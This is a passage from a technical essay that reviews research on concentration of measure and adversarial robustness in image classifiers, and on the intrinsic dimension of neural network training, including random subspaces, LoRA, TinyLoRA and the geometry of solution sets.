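Gilmer and colleagues made a first check on MNIST, where about 100 of the 784 principal axes account for most of the variance in the images. They drew a flat boundary perpendicular to the axis of greatest variance, placed so that 1 percent of the images lay beyond it. The average distance from an image to this region was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Errors on this data can therefore be about five times as far away as the network's were.

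Shafahi and colleagues also showed that the number of pixels alone does not determine how robust a classifier can be. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width quadruples n, but it also doubles every distance between images, and any classifier for the small images can be converted into one for the large images and vice versa. The best achievable robustness, relative to the size of the image, is therefore the same. The theorem still holds because the density of the class rises just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 pixels, although the two datasets have almost the same ambient dimension.

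Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned such checks into a general method. For a given error rate and size of change, they looked for the error region with the smallest share of inputs in or near it. That share is the lowest adversarial error possible under concentration for any classifier with at least that error rate. They could not search every possible region, so when the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They chose the boxes using one set of images and measured the adversarial error on another. Apart from sampling error, the true minimum is no higher than the measured value, but it could be much lower.

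They compared their regions with the robust classifiers of the time, at similar rates of ordinary error:

| Dataset and limit on change | Adversarial error of the best region found | Adversarial error of a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 8.28 percent | 10.70 percent |
| MNIST, straight-line distance 1.5 | 2.12 percent | 20.00 percent |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 29.21 percent | 52.96 percent |

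Concentration could account for most of the adversarial error in the first row, but it left at least 24 percentage points unexplained on CIFAR-10.

Even these figures overstated the effect of concentration. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single flat boundary, which is the best possible shape for Gaussian data when distance is measured in a straight line. On an artificial Gaussian dataset where the correct answer is 84.13 percent, their method gave 84.18 percent, while the boxes had given no useful estimate. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary error rate of about 5 percent and the 8/255 limit, the new method lowered the estimate from 18.1 to 6.3 percent. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the estimate fell from 7.2 to 1.8 percent. The close match in the first row of the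 table therefore seems to have come from a loose estimate.

On CIFAR-10, concentration forces only about one percentage point of adversarial error beyond the ordinary errors. The 2018 theorems are still correct, but they imply little here because these images are not spread out enough. Researchers had to measure the distribution to learn this, since they could not infer it from the number of pixels, and anyone who applies such a theorem to AI goals would need to do the same. The measurements do not show that anyone can train a classifier with such well-placed errors. Prescott and colleagues define their classifier by changing the correct labels to wrong ones inside the chosen region, which a learning algorithm cannot do without already knowing the correct labels.

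### What the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all inputs of at least one class lie in a very small volume. Suppose inputs are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier withstands changes of size ε on nearly all inputs of some class. Those inputs must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to the class. In n dimensions, removing a layer of thickness ε from such a region leaves at most exp(−nε) of its volume, for the same reason that a high-dimensional ball loses most of its volume when its radius shrinks slightly. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, at most about 10<sup>−133</sup> of the volume remains.

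Two classes might occupy the same small region, so a small volume is not sufficient. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition, which requires that few inputs of any class lie within 2ε of the regions where the other classes are concentrated. A classifier can then give each class its own region plus a margin of ε.

Pal and colleagues' example uses the same kind of sphere as the impossibility theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its density rises without limit towards P. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because V is infinite for the first class, the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Pal and colleagues separate the classes with a flat cut at the edge of the first class's patch. In high dimensions, almost all of the second class lies near the equator relative to P, at a distance of about 1.57 from P,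 so a cut about halfway between P and the equator would do even better. It would protect nearly every input in both classes against changes as large as 0.6.

Pal and colleagues call data packed into a small volume "concentrated", a term easily confused with concentration of measure. Later work calls such data "localised". Data spread evenly over a sphere show strong concentration of measure but are not localised. The general theorem of Pal and colleagues shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to find one. They did construct one for data that lie near a few low-dimensional subspaces.

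### Where the question stands in 2026

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested localisation on larger images. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the principal axes, that contains all its images. They expressed this volume as exp(−λn), so a larger λ means tighter packing. For the seed images, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

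At these values the 2018 bound for the cube is too weak to explain real attacks. It could guarantee adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per pixel exceeded about λ/π. For λ = 0.80 that is 0.25, or a change of half the full range for a typical pixel. Real attacks typically need a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less. The volumes may be underestimates, because most of the images in each class were altered copies of far fewer originals. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to apply to real attacks.

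Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to find as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, with several designs and defences, on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Against the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change needed for 90 percent of attacks to succeed fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. If the larger images were just enlarged copies, this figure would stay constant for the best possible classifier. The concentration argument's premise was therefore false for these images, but its prediction that higher-dimensional inputs are easier to attack was correct for the networks people train in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory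 of deep learning, concludes that concentration probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Low-dimensional data may even contribute to the problem. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and the ambient dimension makes two-layer networks with ordinary training more vulnerable to changes that move an input off the surface where the data lie. The gap does not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. Training examples do not vary in the off-surface directions, so training does little to correct the network's response to them. The empty space around the data leaves room for a robust classifier, but also for many accurate classifiers that are not robust.

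Defences have improved in practice but remain incomplete. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the table above withstood attacks within the 8/255 limit on 47 percent of images. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6 percent for a defence that uses randomness, compared with 71.3 percent for the best earlier defence of that type. Prescott and colleagues' estimate implies that concentration would permit more than 93 percent. *VanillaBench* (2026) also found that even the most robust models were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on unchanged images than the median model trained without such defences.

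Part of the remaining difficulty may lie in learning a robust classifier from limited data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a number of examples exponential in the dimension is enough to learn a classifier robust to limited changes in every pixel, if one exists, and that an artificial family of problems requires exponentially many. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) also notes that learning robust functions can require exponentially many examples when nothing is assumed about the data. Faster methods need some assumption about the distribution, and one method it describes assumes isotropic data.

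## How few trainable parameters a task needs

Low dimension can also appear in a network's weights. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that restrict training to a small part of weight space and check whether it still succeeds. It often does, sometimes with a few hundred adjustable numbers in a model with hundreds of millions of weights. These experiments show how few adjustable numbers training needs to reach a given score, but not how many directions it uses without that restriction.

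### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote the weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here θ is the list of all D weights, θ₀ is the usual random starting point, and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. Training keeps θ₀ and P fixed and adjusts only z, a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Each column of P is a random direction of length 1 in weight space, and the matching entry of z is the distance the weights move along it. The weights therefore stay in a flat d-dimensional slice through θ₀, and the slice's orientation does not depend on the task.

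Li and colleagues raised d until the network reached 90 percent of a normally trained network's score. They call the smallest d that reaches this score the problem's intrinsic dimension. "Threshold training dimension" is a more exact name, since other kinds of dimension are also called "intrinsic".

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" includes a toy problem with a known answer. A set of 1,000 weights is divided into ten groups of 100, and the first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. Each requirement removes one degree of freedom, so the solution set has 990 dimensions. A random slice of ten dimensions almost surely meets this set, but a slice of nine almost surely misses it. In the experiment, solutions first appeared with slices of ten dimensions, which matches the number of requirements training has to satisfy.

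Real solution sets are not flat, so researchers have to find the threshold by experiment. The main test used a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 units and ten outputs, for a total of 199,210 weights. It reached the target on MNIST's handwritten digits with d at about 750, or 0.4 percent of the weights. Li and colleagues then varied the depth and width to make 20 versions. The largest had 24.1 times as many weights as the smallest, but the thresholds varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every added weight added a dimension to the solution set.

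As Li and colleagues point out, this result is about the dimension of the solution set, not its volume, because volumes in spaces of different dimension are not comparable. Version (c) of the geometric argument is about the share of the solution set that bad goals occupy, and the threshold gives no information about that share.

Thresholds on other tasks ranged from 4 to more than half a million:

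| Task | Network | Weights (D) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
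| ImageNet photographs | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| The video game Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which helps when neighbouring pixels are related. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way removes that advantage, and the threshold rises from 290 to 1,400. Random labels have a much larger effect. The network in that test needs about 750 numbers to learn the real digits, but 190,000 to memorise 50,000 random labels, or 3.8 numbers per label. The target for random labels was accuracy on the training examples, since nobody can predict random labels on new ones. A large network therefore has a low threshold only if the task has regularities that the network can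 exploit. On ImageNet, the threshold was at least 40 percent of D.

The threshold also depends on the 90 percent target. When Li and colleagues required a score indistinguishable from the best ordinary network's, the threshold varied widely and sometimes came close to D. Accuracy rises slowly near the top of the curve, so a tiny change in the target can change the threshold a lot. On MNIST, 750 parameters are needed to reach 90 percent accuracy, which is poor by modern standards.

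### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the same method to pretrained language models. Here θ₀ is the pretrained model, and z describes only what fine-tuning adds. For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, a full random matrix P with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes to store, so they used a structured random transform that a computer can apply without storing the full matrix. They also tried a variant that uses one of the d numbers for each layer as a scale factor, so that training can change the most important layers more.

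They estimated thresholds for four models on two tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer scaling | QQP, plain | QQP, layer scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
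| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

Later papers often repeat the figure of 200 parameters, which is the 207 in the bottom row, rounded. That result comes from the best of the four models on the smaller task, using the variant with layer scaling. The 90 percent target is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it includes accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 percent accuracy on a two-way question, the target is 76.5 percent, while random guessing scores 50 percent. The restricted model then needs only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

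Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and estimated its thresholds on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The thresholds fell steadily, although pretraining never used the data for those tasks, and remained higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. Larger models also tended to have lower thresholds on MRPC, but this comparison used existing models that differ in their pretraining as well as their size, because training a full series of sizes was too expensive. BERT-Large was an exception, since it needed more parameters than BERT-Base on MRPC without layer scaling.

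Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret pretraining as a form of compression. On their view, a good pretrained model already contains most of what a language task requires, so a few numbers can specify the rest. The figure of 207 would then measure how much the pretrained model lacks for recognising paraphrases, and most of the task's complexity would be in the 355 million weights that stay fixed.

### LoRA

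These results inspired low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which developers now use widely to fine-tune large models cheaply. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learn a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The product BA has the same shape as W₀ but a rank of at most r. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training starts with B at zero, so the model is unchanged at first.

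Hu and colleagues found that a LoRA correction of rank one or two could be enough to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, even though the corrected matrices have a full rank of 12,288. Using rank-4 corrections on two types of matrix shrank the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A LoRA correction with 0.3 million trainable numbers gave RoBERTa-Base an average score of 87.2 on eight language tasks, compared with 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million weights.

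LoRA limits the rank of the correction to a weight matrix, whereas a random subspace limits the number of trainable parameters. Suppose Li and colleagues' method trains a single number, which moves a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns along one random direction. That direction is itself a random matrix and almost certainly has rank 4,096. A rank-one LoRA correction to the same matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, and training determines its direction.

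### Reasoning with 13 trained parameters

Even at rank one, LoRA trains about three million numbers in a model with eight billion weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a much smaller version called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, which writes W as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions to which W sends them, and Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which W stretches them. TinyLoRA keeps only the r directions with the largest singular values and changes the matrix to

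W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v<sub>u</sub>P<sub>u</sub>)Vᵀ.

Each P<sub>i</sub> is a fixed random matrix with r rows and columns, and r is 2 in the main experiments. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v<sub>u</sub>, and several weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can be as low as one. The weight change is linear in these numbers, so TinyLoRA is a case of θ₀ + Pz. But its P is only partly random, because it uses the directions that the pretrained model stretches most.

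Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Under reinforcement learning, the model wrote four solutions to each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer. Its accuracy rose from 76 percent to 91 percent with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), and to 95 percent with 120. Under supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce written solutions, accuracy reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120.

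The size of the gain depends on the evaluation. Another table in the same paper takes its baselines from a different team and puts the untrained model at 88.2 percent on GSM8K, which would leave a gain of less than 4 points. Harder benchmarks are more informative because the untrained model does badly on them. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on a harder set of problems:

| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | 100,352 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
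|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| Olympiad | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gives about two thirds of the average improvement from full training, and training 196 gives 87 percent. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from a different team, so small differences between those figures and the others mean little.

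The starting model makes a large difference. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which has the same number of weights, 196 parameters gave only 29 percent of the improvement from full training. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct needed 504 parameters to get 88 percent of its improvement from full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If so, part of what looks like learning to reason in 26 bytes is recovering something the model had already learned.

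Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning in terms of information. A written solution contains many details, such as the choice of words, and nothing in it marks which ones matter for a correct answer, so supervised training has to absorb them all. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is the reward, which carries at most one bit per attempt, and irrelevant details average out over repeated attempts. This plausibly accounts for the difference between the methods, but it does not explain why 13 numbers are enough, because three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each yield up to 90,000 bits of reward, while 13 numbers of 16 bits hold only 208. They suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, so the same may not be true of tasks that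 require new knowledge.

### Changing the data or the method changes the threshold

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on the same GSM8K problems with 14 kinds of training solution. For each kind, they found the smallest LoRA correction that reached 63 percent accuracy on the training problems. The correction had 1.49 million parameters when the solutions were short programs for a computer to run, 3.92 million when they were one or two sentences of explanation, and 5.2 billion, at or near full rank, when they were bare answers.

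Kinds of solution with lower thresholds also led to better results on new problems. The rank correlation was 0.93 for this model and 0.75 for a smaller one, and it stayed between 0.72 and 0.94 when Prasad and colleagues changed the target accuracy. Longer solutions were not always better, since bare answers had the lowest threshold and the best accuracy on a set of puzzles about number sequences, rotated cubes and counting rectangles. When half of the short explanations led to wrong answers, the threshold rose from 3.92 million parameters to 2.7 billion.

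The best threshold in this study, 1.49 million, is more than 100,000 times the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues used on the same benchmark. The studies differ in the model, the training method, the target and how they restrict the weights, and LoRA cannot train as few as 13 parameters in a model of this size. Any intrinsic dimension reported for GSM8K therefore depends on these details.

Which parameters are trained also matters. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested whether training works best on the weights that matter most to a model. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B answered 60.7 percent of a set of four-choice science questions correctly. Training only its 4,096 largest weights reduced this to 26 percent, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised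 accuracy to 64 percent.

Training failed even though the subspace contained at least one much better model, since leaving all 4,096 weights unchanged would have kept the score at 60.7 percent. Subramanian and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) throughout, and the largest weights may need smaller steps. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, reports that LoRA is also more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. A measured threshold is therefore an upper limit on the number of parameters a task needs, because better settings or a better-placed subspace might reach the same score with fewer.

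One way to find a small solution is to search with more freedom and then compress the result. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this method in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* to bound how far accuracy can fall on new problems. They proved, roughly, that if C bits describe the change to the model and there are m training problems, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is with high probability at most √(0.35C/m) below accuracy on the training problems. With their 456,285 mathematics problems, the bound allows a drop of about 8 percentage points for a change of 8,000 bits. For a change of a million bits, it allows a drop of nearly 90 points, so the guarantee is useless.

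Zhu and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model with rank-64 LoRA. They then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it and rounded each trained number to one of five values. The compressed versions kept 84 to 97 percent of the original's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above that of the model before fine-tuning. When they trained TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning, the guarantees were 15 percent lower on average, so the small subspace contained better solutions than direct training found.

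### Whether ordinary training stays in a small subspace

The two earlier studies constrained the model to a small subspace and found that it could still do the task. Hu and colleagues cite them as showing that trained models "in fact reside on a low intrinsic dimension", which the experiments do not show. Aghajanyan and colleagues are more careful, stating that the guarantee they derived, which depends on d instead of D, covers only models trained inside the subspace, because nobody had proved that ordinary SGD stays in one.

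Li and colleagues' result is surprising because a small subspace chosen at random, before training, is good enough. Some small subspace always contains the result of ordinary training, since the straight line from the starting weights to the final weights is one-dimensional, but nobody knows that line before training. Because the subspace is random, the result is about how many good solutions there are and how widely they spread, not about which of them SGD selects.

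In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) used unrestricted fine-tuning to train Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of computer code. They computed the rank needed to capture 90 percent of the variance in the change to each matrix. At the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, this rank was already 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA correction, and it grew with more training. For one attention matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it was about 2,000.

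This contradicts the idea that fine-tuning naturally makes low-rank changes, at least for long training on code. It does not contradict the random-subspace results, since a change along a single random direction in parameter space also has full rank. Much of the measured rank may also not matter for the task. Adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern of singular values. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning does not usually find them.

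They also compared the scores of LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table gives the best results at LoRA rank 256, which trains about 640 million parameters in this model. The code test is HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the mathematics test is GSM8K.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning | LoRA's share of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, up to 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 26.3 | 85 percent |
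| Raw mathematical text, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3 | 29.3 | 69 percent |
| Programming questions and answers | 49.8 | 49.7 | 100 percent |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4 | 64.2 | 99 percent |

On the raw text, even training 640 million parameters failed to reach the 90 percent target. On programming questions, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, but rank 64 reached only 41.7 after four passes through the data, 84 percent of the score from full fine-tuning. The small thresholds in other studies therefore come mostly from tasks where a pretrained model can use what it has already learned. Learning a large body of new material takes many more parameters, at least with LoRA.

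Two fine-tuning methods can also reach the same accuracy while changing the model in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing singular vectors with large singular values. LoRA added new ones, which they call intruder dimensions, that were nearly orthogonal to every singular vector of the original matrix. In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics. The difference between the methods remained in smaller models where both gave the same accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

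These new directions affected behaviour outside the task. RoBERTa models with more of them became worse at predicting text like their pretraining data (a rank correlation of 0.97), but the number of new directions had no significant relation to accuracy on the fine-tuning task. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder direction in each matrix to 30 percent of its size. This lowered accuracy on the task by 0.1 percent and reduced the damage to the model's earlier abilities by a third.

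After training on one task, LoRA usually did less of this damage than full fine-tuning, though high learning rates could reverse that. After training on six tasks in a row, the LoRA models had lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned ones. A threshold training dimension depends only on whether a model reaches a given score on the chosen task. Models that reach the same score can behave differently outside that task, and a badly chosen goal might show only there.

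## Why a random subspace usually contains a solution

Random slices of weight space succeed because the solution set is enormous, and a network has to satisfy only a few constraints to belong to it. A low threshold training dimension is not evidence that all good networks lie in some small subspace. If they did, a randomly oriented slice would almost certainly miss them.

### Counting constraints

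The toy problem of Li and colleagues, with ten requirements on 1,000 weights, illustrates a general rule. If training succeeds exactly when the D weights satisfy k independent linear equations, the set of solutions has D − k dimensions. Substituting a random slice θ₀ + Pz into the equations leaves k equations in d unknowns. These almost always have a solution if d is at least k, and almost never if d is smaller. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line (d = 1) almost always meets a given plane, which is defined by one equation, but almost never meets a given line, which is defined by two.

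The fully connected MNIST network that Li and colleagues studied has 199,210 weights and a threshold of 750. If its solution set behaves like a flat one, that set has 199,210 − 750 = 198,460 dimensions. From any solution, one could then move in that many independent directions with hardly any change in the training loss, and only the other 750 directions would matter for reaching the target.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proved the linear rule and extended the definition to solution sets of any shape. It defines a set's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional slice meets the set with probability one. Stretching weight space changes volumes but not this number. If the solution set consists of several flat pieces, the number depends only on the piece with the fewest constraints. A low threshold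 therefore shows that at least one large family of solutions exists, but not how many others there are or how their members behave.

The strict definition gives odd results for a bounded solution set. Even a huge ball has intrinsic dimension D, because any slice of lower dimension has some chance of missing it. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest tolerating a small chance of failure or counting points near the set as solutions. Li and colleagues' 90 percent target has a similar effect.

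In practice, a solution set must extend far from the starting weights for a small random subspace to reach it, because training within the subspace has to move the weights a long way. A random 750-dimensional subspace of the MNIST network's weight space contains only a small part of any given direction, so training there typically has to move the weights about 16 times as far as unrestricted training would to satisfy a single linear constraint.

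### Why success comes suddenly

Larsen, Fort and colleagues explained the threshold for solution sets that are not flat in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021). They trained three convolutional networks on small images, in random slices of many dimensions d, and recorded how often training reached a given loss. As d grew, the success rate jumped from 0 to 1 over a narrow range. They called the position of this jump the threshold training dimension and defined it as the smallest d at which at least 90 percent of runs succeed. The threshold was higher for lower target losses.

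Larsen and colleagues' explanation depends on how large the solution set looks from the starting weights. A slice through the starting point contains a solution exactly when one of its directions leads to the solution set. So they project the set onto a sphere of radius 1 around the start and measure the size of the projection by its Gaussian width. This width is half the difference between the largest and smallest inner products of a standard Gaussian vector with points of the projected set, averaged over many draws of the vector.

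A solid ball of radius r in m dimensions has a Gaussian width of about r√m, so the squared width of a set on the unit sphere acts like a dimension. Gordon's escape theorem, from 1988, shows that a random d-dimensional slice very probably misses the set if d plus the squared width is far enough below D. For sets that are convex on the sphere, later mathematicians proved the converse, that the slice very probably hits the set once the sum is large enough. The threshold is then

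D − (Gaussian width)².

For sets of other shapes, the converse guarantees only that the slice hits the set's convex hull, which also includes the gaps between solutions.

A better starting point lowers the threshold because the solution set looks larger from nearby. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking in a random direction in the night sky, where one is more likely to see the moon the closer one is to it. When they trained all the weights for 4 to 16 steps before fixing the slice, the thresholds for high accuracy fell. *The Goldilocks Zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2019) also found that intrinsic dimension depends on the initial weights. The effect of the starting point probably helps explain why pretrained language models need so few trainable parameters, since pretraining may leave them close to solutions for many tasks.

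A slice chosen with knowledge of training can be much smaller than a random one. Larsen and colleagues first trained networks normally, then built slices from the directions in which the weights had moved most. Slices with 20 to 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy in networks with roughly 20,000 to 270,000 weights.

For a loss shaped like a quadratic bowl, the theory gives an explicit formula. Let r<sub>i</sub> be the distance one can move from the bottom along the i-th axis before the loss exceeds the target, and let R be the distance from the start to the bottom. The threshold is at most about

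R²/(R² + r₁²) + R²/(R² + r₂²) + … + R²/(R² + r<sub>D</sub>²).

An axis adds almost 1 to this sum if the bowl is much narrower than R along it, and almost nothing if the bowl is much wider. Suppose the MNIST network had 750 stiff directions in which r<sub>i</sub> is a tenth of R. If r<sub>i</sub> is 100 times R in each of the other 198,460 directions, the bound is about 760. If it is only 10 times R, the bound rises to about 2,700. Because there are so many free directions, slight curvature in them can raise the threshold well above the number of stiff directions.

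This explanation is a concentration argument. In high dimensions, a random d-dimensional slice contains almost exactly d/D of the squared length of any fixed direction. Gordon's theorem extends this result from single directions to whole sets. It requires every orientation of the slice to be equally likely, which holds here because researchers choose the slice uniformly at random. The corresponding premise about image data was false, so the 2018 theorems implied little about real photographs. Low threshold training dimensions thus show high-dimensional reasoning succeeding where directions really are chosen at random, and are no evidence against such reasoning in general.

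### Predicting the threshold

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, tried to calculate the threshold in advance and showed how strongly it depends on the shape of the solution set. If the solutions form a ball of radius ρ whose centre is at distance R from the start, the threshold is about D(1 − ρ²/R²). When the radius is a tenth of the distance, a random slice needs about 99 percent of the D dimensions. A ball would give the MNIST network a threshold of 750 only if the start were almost touching it.

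Even a random slice that reaches the target accuracy barely approaches any particular solution chosen in advance. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the distance from a fixed target to the nearest point in a random d-dimensional slice is typically √(1 − d/D) times the target's distance from the starting point. For the MNIST network with d = 750, that is 99.8 percent of the original distance. The slice reaches the target accuracy because so many other solutions exist.

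The direction from the start to a solution also matters. In a quadratic bowl, let λ<sub>i</sub> be the curvature along axis i, and let Δ<sub>i</sub> be the distance from the start to the bottom along that axis. For a slice of d dimensions, Cheng and colleagues find a number κ that satisfies

d = the sum of λ<sub>i</sub>/(λ<sub>i</sub> + κ) over all axes.

They then predict that the best point in the slice has an excess loss of about half of

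the sum of κλ<sub>i</sub>Δ<sub>i</sub>²/(λ<sub>i</sub> + κ) over all axes.

The threshold is the smallest d that reduces this excess loss to the target. A larger slice has a smaller κ, which reduces every term. Distance along a stiff axis adds much more loss than the same distance along a flat one. If the whole displacement lies along perfectly flat axes, the start is already a solution and the threshold is zero. Larsen and colleagues' formula uses only the total distance, so it gives the same threshold whether the displacement lies along stiff or flat axes. In experiments with artificial bowls and with curvature from real networks, the new formula came close to the measured thresholds.

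Cheng and colleagues also prove a limit on the width of the jump when the solution set is convex near the start. Random slices contain a solution at least 90 percent of the time when d is above the middle of the jump by 5.4√D, and at most 10 percent when d is below it by the same amount. For 199,210 weights, this margin is about 2,400 dimensions, more than three times the measured threshold of 750. The theorem therefore locates the jump but gives little information about how sharp it is in a network of this size.

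### Random changes that improve a pretrained model

A threshold measures dimension, but the share of nearby models that perform well is closer to a measure of volume. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, estimated this share for pretrained language models. They added independent Gaussian noise to every weight and then tested the altered model without any further training. They define the solution density as the probability that such a change raises the model's score by at least m:

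δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the list of pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each weight.

Gan and Isola made 500 randomly altered versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, none of the altered versions of the smallest model matched or beat the original, but 64 percent did for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 to 60 percent. This share also grew with model size when they counted only definite improvements, such as 5 percent.

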